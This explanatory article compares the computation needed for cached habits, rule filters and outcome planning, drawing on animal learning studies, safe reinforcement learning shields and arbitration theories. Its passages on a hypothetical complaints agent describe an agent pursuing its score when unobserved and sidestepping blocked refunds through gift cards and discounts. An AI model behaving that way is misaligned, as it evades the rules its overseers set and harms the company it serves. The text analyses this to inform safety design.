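# Inference cost of habitual rule-following versus model-based outcome pursuit

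## What are habitual rule-following and model-based outcome pursuit?

Habitual rule-following and model-based outcome pursuit are two ways for an agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) to choose what to do. In habitual rule-following, the agent applies something it has already stored, such as a rule or a practised response. In model-based outcome pursuit, it predicts the result of each available action and picks the action with the best predicted result. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) illustrates the difference with the journey home from work. A commuter can drive a familiar route quickly and with little thought. If her partner has asked her to buy toilet paper on the way, however, the usual route will take her home without it. She has to remember the errand and use what she knows of the local streets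 to plan a route past a shop. Planning takes more work than following the habit, but it lets her adapt to the errand.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the distinction to a dispute among psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century over how rats learn mazes. Stimulus-response theorists held that learning strengthens a link between a situation and a response, until seeing a junction triggers a turn. Edward Tolman held that the rat builds a map of the maze and uses it to find the way. One finding in his favour was that rats that had explored a maze without reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. They had learned the layout before any reward could strengthen a response.

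### Model-free and model-based control

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward, later formalized both kinds of choice. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A reward is a number that scores the immediate result. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines the value of a state as the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. For the commuter, being on the ring road brings no reward in itself, but it has a high value because the road leads home.

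An agent that knew the value of every action in every state would only have to pick the highest. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. In its simplest form, without the discount that usually shrinks later rewards, this value satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and "max" takes the best action a′ available in each.

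In model-based control, or planning, the agent works this out when it chooses. It uses a model, its estimates of P and R, to follow each action to its likely next states, then each action available from there, and so on, adding up reward along the way. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the approach as two stages, estimating the model from data and then planning with it.

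Model-free control does without the model. The agent keeps a running estimate of each Q(s, a) and corrects it a little after every experience. In Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracket measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the old estimate. The agent does all this work during learning. To choose, it looks up the stored values and takes the action with the largest, so that, as Dolan and Dayan put it, memory replaces computation. A stored mapping from situations to actions or action values is a cached policy, whatever goal the agent learned it for.

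Researchers commonly equate model-free control with habit, though not all do. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) acknowledges the dispute but adopts this view, and tests it against a rival account in which a planner selects whole practised sequences of actions. In both accounts, the agent carries out a practised routine without making a new prediction of each step's outcome.

### The devaluation test

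A rat's lever press for food can look the same whether it comes from a habit or a plan. Experimenters tell the two apart by changing the food's value after training, away from the lever.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, illustrate the difference with a simplified version of the task. The rat can press the lever or enter the food tray. Pressing and then entering obtains the food, for a reward of 1, and any other order earns 0. A planner represents the whole chain, from the press to the food in the tray to the food in the mouth. A model-free agent stores only a number for each action, which at the start of the task is 1 for pressing and 0 for entering. If the experimenter then makes the food repellent, so that its reward falls to 0 or below, the planner runs through the chain, finds the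 repellent food at the end and stops pressing. The model-free agent's value for pressing stays at 1. The agent has no record that this value came from food, so it can only correct it by pressing again and experiencing the new result.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran the test on hungry rats that earned one food by pressing a lever and received another regardless of what they did. The experimenters then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. They tested both groups at the lever without food, a procedure called extinction, so that the rats couldn't learn anything new about what a press brings. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the other group. They had combined two separate pieces of knowledge, that pressing yields this food and that this food is now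 bad, which is characteristic of planning. Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training pressed less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes of feeding on that flavour than after the same time with another one.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever after its food has been devalued is acting from habit. Daw and colleagues review experiments in which rats did this after long training with one lever and one food. Bouton (2021) observes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that such a rat works for a pellet it would reject if offered. Long practice does not guarantee a habit. In Bouton's laboratory, about 360 pairings of press and reward can produce one when the rat is free to press throughout a session. But rats that could earn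 food only during a 30-second tone, and not in every tone, still planned after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings. Theories of arbitration concern the process that decides whether habit or planning controls a choice.

The devaluation test is harder to interpret in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported that volunteers with three days of training kept pressing a key for a food after eating their fill of it, while volunteers with one day of training cut back. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the devaluation was not fully working, because a volunteer who is full may still want a snack for later and press the key on purpose. They replaced the food with money, turned one of the two outcomes into a loss, and analysed 107 students who had trained for one day or three.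 The length of training made no difference, and most participants adjusted to the new payoffs. Habit-like responding was more common among participants for whom the devaluation had worked poorly, including people who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies. Continued responding is therefore good evidence of habit only if the experimenter has shown that the person no longer wants the outcome.

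### Rule against outcome, stored against computed

The devaluation test examines how an agent chooses, not what it values, and the word "rule" obscures this difference. A commuter who always turns left at the church and never runs a red light is following rules in the loose sense. She turns left only to get home, and would take another route if the road closed for good. But she stops at red lights even when running one would get her home sooner.

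The red-light rule is an action constraint, which forbids or requires kinds of action regardless of the result in a particular case. Getting home is an outcome objective, a goal defined over states of the world, and an agent pursuing it values actions only for what they bring about. An agent can act on either a constraint or an objective by retrieving a stored response or by computing a new one, which gives four combinations.

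| | Stored: the agent recalls a response | Computed: the agent works out the choice on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| **Action constraint** | A driver brakes at a red light without thinking, even on an empty road at night. | A builder who refuses ever to make a promise he will break works through next month's jobs before agreeing to a date. |
| **Outcome objective** | A commuter checks the traffic report before leaving work, out of habit, because it helps her get home sooner. | The same commuter plans a new route past a shop. |

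The traffic report example comes from Kool and colleagues, who use it to show that a habit can serve a goal and even trigger planning. In the less familiar case of the builder, the rule requires a forecast, but it is still a constraint because it forbids a false promise even when one would win him a profitable contract. He uses the forecast only to determine whether the promise would be false. An action filter is the computation that applies a constraint by testing a proposed action and passing or rejecting it. It can require as little computation as noticing a red lamp or as much as the builder's month of scheduling. Outcome search, in the bottom right cell, is the computation in which the agent simulates several courses of action and compares their results.

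The devaluation test cannot distinguish all four cells. A builder who keeps a promise after the job has stopped paying also acts against the outcome's current value, and he may have thought hard before doing so. Persistence suggests habit in a rat because we assume that rats don't press levers out of duty. In a person or an AI system, persistence could equally come from a constraint.

The statement that following rules takes less computation than calculating consequences combines two claims. The first is that, for the same goal, recalling a response takes less computation than planning one. The second is that acting on a constraint takes less computation than acting on an outcome objective. Whether the second claim holds depends on how much prediction the constraint requires and how much of the outcome pursuit the agent has already cached.

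### Short against fast

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a program, goal or policy in some fixed language. Inference cost is the computation, time or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) used to make one decision after training. Researchers who study people often use time. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) gave volunteers at most 1.2 seconds to respond in a devaluation test, on the expectation that habits produce a response quickly and that withholding it takes longer.

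In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a shorter program for perfect play can need more computation per move than a longer one. One perfect player is a short program that tries every continuation to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. A programmer can write it in perhaps 400 characters, or 3,200 bits, but it goes through 549,946 positions, counting repeats, to choose the opening move. Another perfect player is a table with the right move for each of the 4,520 positions in which the game is still open. Naming one of nine squares takes four bits, so the moves alone fill about 18,000 bits, but each decision is a single lookup. The two play equally well, so whether a learner settled on the search program or the table would depend on whether it favoured short solutions or fast ones.

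The table is fast to use, but filling it in requires running the search beforehand, so caching moves the work from the moment of choice to an earlier time.

Stored solutions can be short, however. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* classifies an algorithm as model-free only if it needs substantially less memory than a full model would. In a world of 1,000 states with 10 actions in each, a table of action values has 10,000 entries, while a complete list of transition probabilities can have 10 million. Some solutions are both short and fast. In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The rule "leave a multiple of four whenever you can" is shorter than a search program and needs no search.

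### Two goals that fit the same training

These distinctions matter for artificial intelligence because developers train a network on its behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Dolan and Dayan describe a similar problem in a laboratory task. In its final phase, a model-based and a model-free controller would make the same choices for different reasons, so those choices alone could not show which controller had produced them.

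Suppose a company trains an AI agent to handle customer complaints and penalises every refund the agent issues without authorisation. By the end of training, the agent issues no unauthorised refunds. It may have acquired an action constraint against them, or it may have acquired an outcome objective, such as a high score from its supervisors, and learned to predict accurately that an unauthorised refund would lower the score. Both goals lead to the same action in every training case, so the training data cannot show which one the agent acquired. The goals lead to different actions when an unauthorised refund would raise the agent's score and nobody will check it.

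What the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A bias towards short descriptions would favour the goal that takes fewer bits to specify, while a bias towards less computation would favour the goal that takes less computation to act on. As noughts and crosses shows, these can be different goals.

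Less reassuringly, pressure to reduce computation could also leave the agent's outcome objective in place and merely cache the behaviour that serves it. The agent would then decline unauthorised refunds out of habit, having learned the habit because it improved its score. It would save as much computation as an agent with a stored constraint and behave the same way on familiar cases, but if it later planned its actions, it would choose them to improve its score.

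## How much computation does each need to make one decision?

The computation needed to plan an action multiplies with each further step the agent looks ahead, while recalling an action from a cached policy takes the same amount however distant its consequences are. Let b be the number of actions available at each step and d the number of steps the agent looks ahead. A full search tries every action, then every action that could follow it, and so on, which produces bᵈ sequences of actions. The agent has to evaluate the end state of each sequence. A cached policy requires only b look-ups, one for each available action. With ten actions available at each step, searching four steps ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and searching eight steps ahead takes 100 million, while the cached policy takes 10 look-ups in both cases.

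The computation needed for one look-up depends on how the values are stored. In a small problem they are kept in a table, and a computer can read an entry almost instantly. *A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems* (Fard and Trappenberg, 2017) compares stored values to "a big lookup-table", but its program keeps them in a neural network, which has to calculate each value from its weights. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on machine learning for controlling machines, some networks that learn to operate robots from demonstrations have billions of weights. One response from such a network can therefore take billions of multiplications. The amount of computation stays the same however far ahead the consequences lie, but a search that used the network to evaluate end states would have to repeat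 it for each one.

### Searching less than the whole tree

Practical planners rarely examine every sequence. A planner can stop early and use a cached value in place of everything beyond that point, a method that Kool and colleagues call "plan-until-habit". Searching two steps instead of four cuts the evaluations from 10,000 to 100, but the plan can be only as good as the cached values where the search stops. An agent can also use cached values to choose which actions to consider, as Kool and colleagues suggest may happen in human thought. An agent that considers only the three most promising actions at each of the four steps evaluates 81 end states.

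Pruning means abandoning a branch that can't beat the best plan found so far. A commuter who has found a 20-minute route home can drop any alternative that has already taken 25 minutes without working out the rest. This never rules out the best route, but it saves much computation only if she finds a good route early. Sampling means simulating n randomly selected sequences of d steps each, which takes n × d simulated steps however many actions are available. A hundred sequences of four steps take 400 simulated steps, but they may not include the best plan.

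The figure bᵈ is the computation needed for a complete search, but an agent that accepts a somewhat worse plan can pursue an outcome with much less.

### A filter needs something to propose actions

The counts so far compare two ways of pursuing the same goal. An action constraint adds another operation, the check, which can only test actions that another process proposes. For example, a customer-complaints agent with a rule against unauthorised refunds still has to decide whether to apologise, offer a replacement or pass the case to a manager, because the rule does not rank these options. The exception is a rule that permits only one action, such as "send every complaint about an injury to the legal department", which works as a stored response.

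The cost of acting under a constraint therefore depends on what proposes the actions and on when the filter tests them.

**A cached proposer with a filter.** The agent proposes actions from its cached policy, and the filter tests each one until one passes. If the filter rejects a share p of proposals, and each proposal is independent of the others, the agent needs 1/(1 − p) proposals on average. That means two proposals if the filter rejects half, ten if it rejects nine in ten, and a hundred if it rejects 99 in a hundred.

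Real proposals may not be independent, because a policy that always proposes its highest-valued action would keep proposing the same forbidden one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) avoid this by having the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The filter takes the first safe action on the list, or substitutes one itself if none is safe. The share p can also change with training. In one version of their system, the agent is penalized for each rejected proposal and so learns to make fewer. In another, the agent receives whatever reward the substitute earned, which gives it no reason to stop proposing the forbidden action. Both versions keep the filter running after training, because even penalties do not guarantee that the agent has given up every unsafe action.

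**Outcome search alone.** The agent evaluates all 10,000 end states and checks nothing.

**Search with a filter on the final answer.** The agent searches as before and ranks complete plans, and the filter tests them in order, starting with the best. Suppose the filter forbids half the actions at every step, regardless of plan quality. Only one four-step plan in 16 passes, so the filter tests 16 plans on average to find one. This takes about 30 checks, because the filter drops each plan at the first forbidden action. The filter adds little to the computation the search needs, but it doesn't reduce it either. It needs more checks if the highest-ranked plans tend to be forbidden, which is also when the constraint matters most.

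**Search with a filter at every step.** Rejecting an action early removes every plan that begins with it. If the filter rejects half of the ten actions at each of four steps, the agent has 5⁴ = 625 end states to evaluate instead of 10,000. The filter checks ten actions at the start, then ten more after each action that passes, for a total of 10 + 50 + 250 + 1,250 = 1,560 checks. The agent avoids 9,375 evaluations, so it saves computation if a check requires less than about 6 times the computation of an evaluation.

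A filter that forbids only one action in ten is much less efficient. It needs 8,200 checks and leaves 9⁴ = 6,561 end states. It avoids 3,439 evaluations, so it saves computation only if a check takes less than about 0.42 times the computation of an evaluation.

| Design | Filter forbids half the actions | Filter forbids one action in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cached proposer with filter | 10 look-ups, about 2 checks | 10 look-ups, about 1.1 checks |
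| Outcome search alone | 10,000 evaluations | 10,000 evaluations |
| Search, filter on the final answer | 10,000 evaluations, about 30 checks | 10,000 evaluations, about 5 checks |
| Search, filter at every step | 625 evaluations, 1,560 checks | 6,561 evaluations, 8,200 checks |

For a filter that leaves k of the b actions at every step, the break-even cost of a check, measured in evaluations, is

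(bᵈ − kᵈ) / (b + bk + bk² + … + bkᵈ⁻¹)

In a deeper search, each check can use more computation and the filter will still save computation overall, because an early rejection removes more of a deeper tree. Over ten steps instead of four, the filter that forbids one action in ten saves computation as long as each check takes no more than about 1.5 times the computation of an evaluation.

Many ordinary rules forbid even less than that. The rule against running red lights removes one action at some junctions and none on the road between them, where the filter only adds checks. An agent can also get the computational savings of the halving filter without a constraint. A commuter who never considers the motorway at rush hour, because it has never been the quickest way home, is narrowing her search to get home quickly, not to follow a rule.

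### What a check costs

The rules that need the least computation test a surface feature of the act. To follow "Never use the refund command", the agent makes one comparison between the command it is about to run and a name on a list. "Never issue a refund without authorisation" depends on a fact about the situation, so the agent has to find the authorisation in the case record and may have to judge whether a manager's "fine by me" counts. "Do nothing that leads to harm" depends on consequences, so the agent has to predict what would happen next.

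The wording of a rule does not always show which kind of test it needs. To enforce "Never drive off a cliff", a filter has to detect states from which the car can no longer avoid the fall, although the rule sounds like one about the car's position. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A filter that tested only the present position would let the car continue until it was too late to brake.

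Tests of consequences also differ in how much computation they need. In model predictive shielding, which Schoellig and colleagues describe, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup routine, such as braking to a halt. This takes about as many simulated steps as the filter looks ahead. In the tree with ten actions and four steps, a full search without a filter simulates 11,110 steps, counting the intermediate ones. With a four-step test of every action, the filter that forbids half of them reduces the total to 7,020, while the filter that forbids one in ten raises it to 40,180. If the backup routine fails but some other continuation might be safe, the filter has to search for one within that check.

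Following a constraint may take less computation than a full outcome search, even when each test takes a lot. If a cached proposer suggests actions, each test simulates four steps, and half of all proposals pass, the agent simulates eight steps on average. It can stop at the first action that passes instead of comparing all the alternatives. An agent with an outcome objective can stop early in the same way, by taking the first action whose predicted result is good enough, so this reduction in computation is possible with either kind of goal.

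Constraints require less computation when they concern only a small part of the world. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To follow that rule, a controller needs to know about only the water level and the valve. To minimize energy use, it also has to learn how the heater's consumption varies with the level. The computation needed to build their filter depends on the rule and a simplified model of whatever bears on it, not on irrelevant details of the environment. The rule "Do nothing that leads to harm" lacks this advantage because almost any fact could bear on whether an action does harm.

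### Shields computed in advance

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, the study of how to train and run agents without breaking safety rules, have built working filters and measured how much computation they use. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their filter, which they call a shield, before the agent starts to learn. A designer writes the rule in a formal language and supplies the simplified model. A program then treats safety as a game in which the environment may respond in any way the model allows, and finds the states from which the agent can always avoid a violation. The shield permits an action only if it is sure to lead to one of those states.

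In the water tank example, this replaces a test of an action's consequences with a test of the current situation. The level has to stay below 100 litres. With the valve open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and possibly nothing flows out. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in position for at least three seconds after each change, so opening it can add six litres before it can be closed again. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the level is above 93. While the tank is running, the shield only has to compare the level with 93, because the program has already computed the consequences on a game with 602 states. Computing the shield took less than a second, and the shields for two grid worlds and a simulated car took two seconds or less each.

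This worked because the models were small. For machines that move continuously, Schoellig and colleagues describe a comparable method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It calculates in advance which states in a grid allow the machine to stay within its limits. Looking up the result takes little computation, but the computation needed to fill the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 grid points for each quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

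A control barrier function is a formula for the machine's margin of safety, and it doesn't need the grid. The filter checks only one step ahead, to make sure the next action won't use up too much of that margin. But engineers often struggle to find a valid formula for a complicated machine, and the formula usually rules out some safe states.

### Filters that run a model at every step

A predictive safety filter looks ahead each time it makes a decision. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a version that receives a proposed action and searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close to the proposal as possible, keeps the machine within its limits throughout, and ends in a region where a simple backup controller can keep it safe. The filter applies the first action of the sequence, then solves the problem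 again at the next step. If it finds no such sequence, it tries shorter ones and eventually hands over to the backup controller.

This filter enforces a constraint by planning, so it may save little compared with planning for an outcome. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) reports times for three methods on the same computer. A full planner, designed to keep its plans safe despite disturbances, took 5.2 seconds on average. Checking only whether any plan met the constraints took 4.4 seconds on average. The check's times were also much more predictable, with a maximum of 6.8 seconds compared with 42 for the planner. The paper's learned filter took 0.14 seconds on average. In these tests, doing work in advance saved far more time than testing a constraint instead of looking for the best plan.

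*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive filter for a four-legged robot that walks with a cached policy. The policy converts desired footholds into joint movements 50 times a second. The filter simulates the next five footsteps, about 150 steps of a physics simulator, and leaves the planned footholds unchanged if it predicts no collision. Otherwise it samples and simulates 512 alternative sequences of footholds, then repeats this twice with better starting guesses. Replacing the planned footholds therefore takes about 1,500 simulations, compared with one to check them. A graphics processor runs many of these simulations at once, but the filter still plans only three times a second.

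More computation could make the robot less safe. With a standard sampling method, raising the number of rounds from one to six reduced the violations in the filter's own plans from 13.5 to 8.4 per run. But it also increased the planning time from 111 to 570 milliseconds, and the robot touched obstacles during 51 timesteps instead of 31. The robot kept walking while the filter worked, so the longer searches produced plans for a position it had already left. Computing at the moment of choice therefore takes time in which the world can change, as well as energy and hardware.

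Shirwatkar and colleagues also tried two filters that needed less computation per cycle, a Hamilton-Jacobi filter and a barrier function. To make them workable, they treated the robot's motion as that of a unicycle. The robot hit more obstacles with these filters than with the one that simulated its whole body.

Engineers can also cache the predictions themselves. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024) adds a look-ahead correction to a barrier function. Calculating the correction from simulations was too slow for rapid checks, so the researchers trained a model to estimate it. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) takes a similar approach for cars driven at the limits of their handling, training the filter on trajectories along the boundary between safe and unsafe states. It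 still describes efficient look-ahead at scale as an open challenge. A learned check of consequences can be as quick as a cached choice of action, but it is reliable only in situations its training has prepared it for.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A surface test ignores most of what an action does, so it takes little computation but misses other actions with the same effect. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, describes how this can play out when an agent searches for the best outcome. If the agent's designers notice that it prefers some undesirable plan X and add a penalty that covers X, the agent may next choose X′, the most similar plan that does not trigger the penalty.

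Suppose the complaints agent searches for whatever makes customers happiest, and its designers block the refund command. The agent sends a gift card for the same amount. The designers block gift cards, and the agent applies a 100 per cent discount to the customer's next order. Each new entry on the list of blocked actions adds one more comparison, and the agent can still find something that is not on the list. The designers could instead forbid any action that gives away the company's money without authorisation. But the filter would then need prediction again, to work out whether each action would cause money to leave the company.

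A filter that catches nearly all forbidden plans may still fail to stop the agent from choosing one. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 plans in the tree give away money without authorisation, that the agent ranks these 50 above all the others, and that the filter catches 49 of them, or 98 per cent. An agent that searches the whole tree will find the remaining one and choose it, so it breaks the intended rule every time.

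A proposer that uses cached responses is less likely to find the gap in the filter, because it doesn't search for one. When the filter rejects a refund, the policy offers its next stored response, which may be an apology. This protection can disappear if training continues with the filter in place. If the agent's reward still depends on happy customers, it can learn by trial and error that gift cards pass the filter and earn the reward, then store that response and get around the rule without searching.

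Incomplete tests also fail by accident. Shirwatkar and colleagues' filter steers the robot by changing where its feet should land. Most of the remaining collisions happened when a leg hit something while moving between safe footholds, or when the policy took an extra step that was not in the plan.

### An outcome policy can be as fast as a rule

Comparing a rule that needs little computation with a search that needs a lot leaves out agents that pursue an outcome without searching. In the example with ten actions, a cached policy that serves an outcome takes 10 look-ups and no checks, which is slightly less computation than a cached proposer with a filter needs. Training can also build a constraint into a cached policy by giving forbidden actions low stored values. That policy takes 10 look-ups too, the same computation as the policy that serves an outcome.

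Schoellig and colleagues describe a common way to build fast outcome policies. Engineers run a slow planner in advance on many situations, record what it does in each, and train a network to imitate it. The network is often much faster than the planner and takes the same time for every decision, which is the main reason for using it. Engineers have put such networks into the electronic control units of cars. The network imitates the planner imperfectly and may exceed limits that the planner stayed within, so much of the research is about preventing this.

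An agent can use its model to train its own habits. In Dyna, a 1990 architecture that Kool and colleagues review, the agent uses its model to generate imaginary experience between decisions and updates its cached values as if that experience were real. When it has to choose, it just looks up those values. Its habits can then reflect plans for situations it has simulated but never encountered.

Cached outcome policies go out of date, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A rule against unauthorised refunds doesn't depend on customers' tastes, so it stays valid when those tastes change. The agent therefore doesn't have to relearn the rule, but relearning isn't part of inference cost, and the policy that proposes actions for the rule to filter still has to keep up with what customers want.

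Caching also doesn't have to tie a controller to one outcome. Fard and Trappenberg's program controls a simulated two-joint arm that has to reach a target. Its "planning" controller is a network that takes the positions of the arm and the target and returns a movement. The movement changes if the target moves, even though the network never compares possible movements. The "habitual" controller also receives the target's position. The researchers gave the habitual controller priority, reasoning that habits are faster, but both controllers produced an action at every step.

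## When do people and animals plan instead of acting from habit?

Studies of brain damage suggest that rats can both plan a response and act from habit, and that they normally select between the two. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still plan their lever presses after enough training to produce a habit in a healthy rat. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, act from habit even after only moderate training. Daw and colleagues infer that each system can substitute for the other, so a theory has to explain which one controls a choice when both are working.

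Four theories of arbitration between planning and habit give different answers. In all four, both systems pursue the same reward, so the theories explain when an agent plans toward an outcome and when it uses a cached policy, but not when it follows a constraint on its actions.

### Using the less uncertain estimate

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever system, habit or planning, has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. The planning system's estimate can be wrong because the animal does not yet know what each action leads to, or because the brain cannot search every possibility. The second kind of error grows with each further step of search.

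A cached value involves no search, so it has no search error, but it needs more experience to become accurate. When a rat finds food in the tray, planning lets it immediately revise its estimate for every action that leads there. In model-free learning, the value of entering the tray rises first, and the value of pressing the lever rises over later trials. The planner's estimates are therefore more certain at the start, and cached values improve more with practice.

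An example with invented numbers shows how control can shift from planning to habit. Suppose that after n rewarded trials, the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of a cached value is 0.5/n, and the variance of the planner's estimate is 0.1/n plus 0.004 for each step of search. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so the planner's estimate is more certain until trial 50, when both variances are 0.01. After that, the cached value is more certain and the press becomes a habit. Entering the tray is only one step from the food, so the planner's estimate stays more certain until trial 100.

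The world can change, so old experience gradually becomes less relevant. If the rat never has more than 80 trials' worth of relevant experience, pressing the lever still becomes a habit, but entering the tray never does. If the rat divides its time between two levers that deliver different foods, it has only 40 trials' worth for each lever, and neither press becomes a habit.

Daw and colleagues' simulations produced this pattern, and so have experiments with rats. Rats form a habit after long training with one lever and one food, but not after equally long training with two actions and two foods. Even after long training, rats visit the food tray less often once the food has lost its value, although the evidence for this is weaker. In the main experiment, the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the healthy rats with two groups that had brain damage.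 The theory was built to explain these findings, so explaining them is a weaker test than predicting new ones would be.

In this theory, limited computation makes a plan less accurate, but the time and effort of planning don't count against it. Both systems work out their estimates at every choice, even when the brain uses the cached estimate. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that a practised choice would then take as long as a new one. They add that practice shifts brain activity from areas associated with planning to areas associated with movement, which suggests that planning stops when a habit takes over.

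### Planning only when it is worth the time

In Keramati and colleagues' theory, the agent plans only if better information is worth more than the time it takes to get. The habitual system stores a range of possible values for each action, with a probability for each. The agent uses these to calculate how much it would gain, on average, from learning an action's true value. This is the value of perfect information, or VPI. The agent plans for action a in state s if

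VPI(s, a) > R̄ × τ

Here τ is the time needed to work out the action's value, and R̄ is the average reward the agent has been earning per unit of time. Their product is the reward the agent gives up by stopping to think.

Information has value only if it would change the choice. For an action that currently looks inferior, the gain comes from discovering that its true value q is higher than the value of the best-looking action:

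VPI = Σ P(q) × max(0, q − Q(best))

Learning more about the action that currently looks best helps only if it turns out to be worse than the second best, so the term in brackets becomes max(0, Q(second best) − q).

Suppose a rat has learned that lever A is worth 6 units of food, while lever B is worth either 2 or 8 with equal probability, for an average of 5. Without planning, the rat presses A. Planning to work out B's value helps only if the answer is 8, when the rat would switch and gain 2 units. The value of perfect information (VPI) is therefore ½ × 2 = 1 unit. If planning takes two seconds and the rat usually earns 0.3 units a second, it forgoes 0.6 units by planning, so planning is worthwhile. If it usually earns 0.8 units a second, it would forgo 1.6 units and should press A immediately.

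Now suppose more practice has narrowed the possible values of B to 4.5 and 5.5. Neither is above 6, so the information is worth nothing and the rat has no reason to plan, even if it has plenty of time. In this theory, practice produces a habit because further thought would no longer change the decision.

Keramati and colleagues simulated the devaluation test after 40 and 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the simulated rats were still planning and stopped pressing for the devalued food. By about trial 100, they had stopped planning, and those trained for 240 trials kept pressing. The test delivered no food, so their average reward then fell, and time spent thinking meant giving up less reward. After a delay, they began to plan again.

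The theory also fits evidence about the speed of choices. Rats learning a maze often pause at a junction and look from one path to the other, and they do this less with practice. In a study of people who had to learn which of two symbols called for a response, reaction times fell once they had found the rule and rose again when the experimenters reversed it. Movement time stayed the same, so the delay seems to have come from deciding. However, the theory predicts that reaction time grows linearly with the number of options, while in unpractised people it grows with the logarithm of that number.

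The two theories make different predictions about a rat that has long practice with two levers, one of which delivers a much better food. Keramati and colleagues predict that the rat will act from habit, because it has nothing to gain from checking which lever is better. Daw and colleagues' theory predicts that the rat will keep planning, because uncertainty depends on how much experience the rat has with each lever, not on the difference between the foods. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

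Their theory also assumes that planning reveals an action's true value. This is plausible when the animal knows its surroundings well, but planning may not help at the start of a new task. In that case, the animal would waste time planning when its cached values were poorest.

### Comparing reliability or earnings

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed that the brain tracks how well the habit and planning systems have each been predicting. In Kool and colleagues' account of this theory, a system is reliable when its recent prediction errors are small, and its reliability determines how much weight it gets. A commuter whose knowledge of the streets has been accurate all week, but whose usual drive has taken anything from 20 minutes to an hour, would give more weight to planning. In this theory, the brain blends the two systems' values according to their overall reliability, instead of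 choosing one system or comparing them separately for each action. The theory also includes a fixed bias towards habit, to reflect the effort of planning.

Brain scans offer some support for the theory. Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, found that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front and side of the brain, varied with the reliability of both systems, replicating an earlier result from the same research group. The activity followed the reliability of the better system most closely. This correlation does not establish that the region makes the decision.

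*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) proposes instead that the agent compares how much reward each system earns. The agent keeps a running average for each system in the current task and subtracts a penalty from planning's average for the effort it takes. Suppose planning earns 6 points per choice, habit earns 5, and the effort of planning feels like losing 2 points. The extra point doesn't make up for the effort. If every reward becomes five times larger, planning earns 5 points more than habit and is worth the effort. If the two systems earn the same, planning is not worth the effort, however large the rewards.

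Independent evidence supports the idea that people weigh mental effort against reward. In experiments that Kool and colleagues review, people who could choose between two tasks tended to avoid the more mentally demanding one, but they were more willing to do demanding tasks for higher pay.

Comparing average earnings also addresses a difficulty for Keramati and colleagues' theory. If an agent needs a demanding calculation to decide whether to plan, it has already used some of the effort it was trying to save. Keramati and colleagues reply that a direct formula gives the VPI, so the calculation should be much quicker than a search. In the earnings theory, the agent does even less, because the decision to plan becomes a cached response based on how much reward planning has brought in the past.

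### The two-step task

Most of the evidence about arbitration in people comes from a game called the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). In a popular version, the player chooses one of two spaceships and flies to one of two planets. Each ship goes to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent. On the planet, the player chooses between two aliens, each of which may give treasure. Each alien's probability of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the player has to keep learning.

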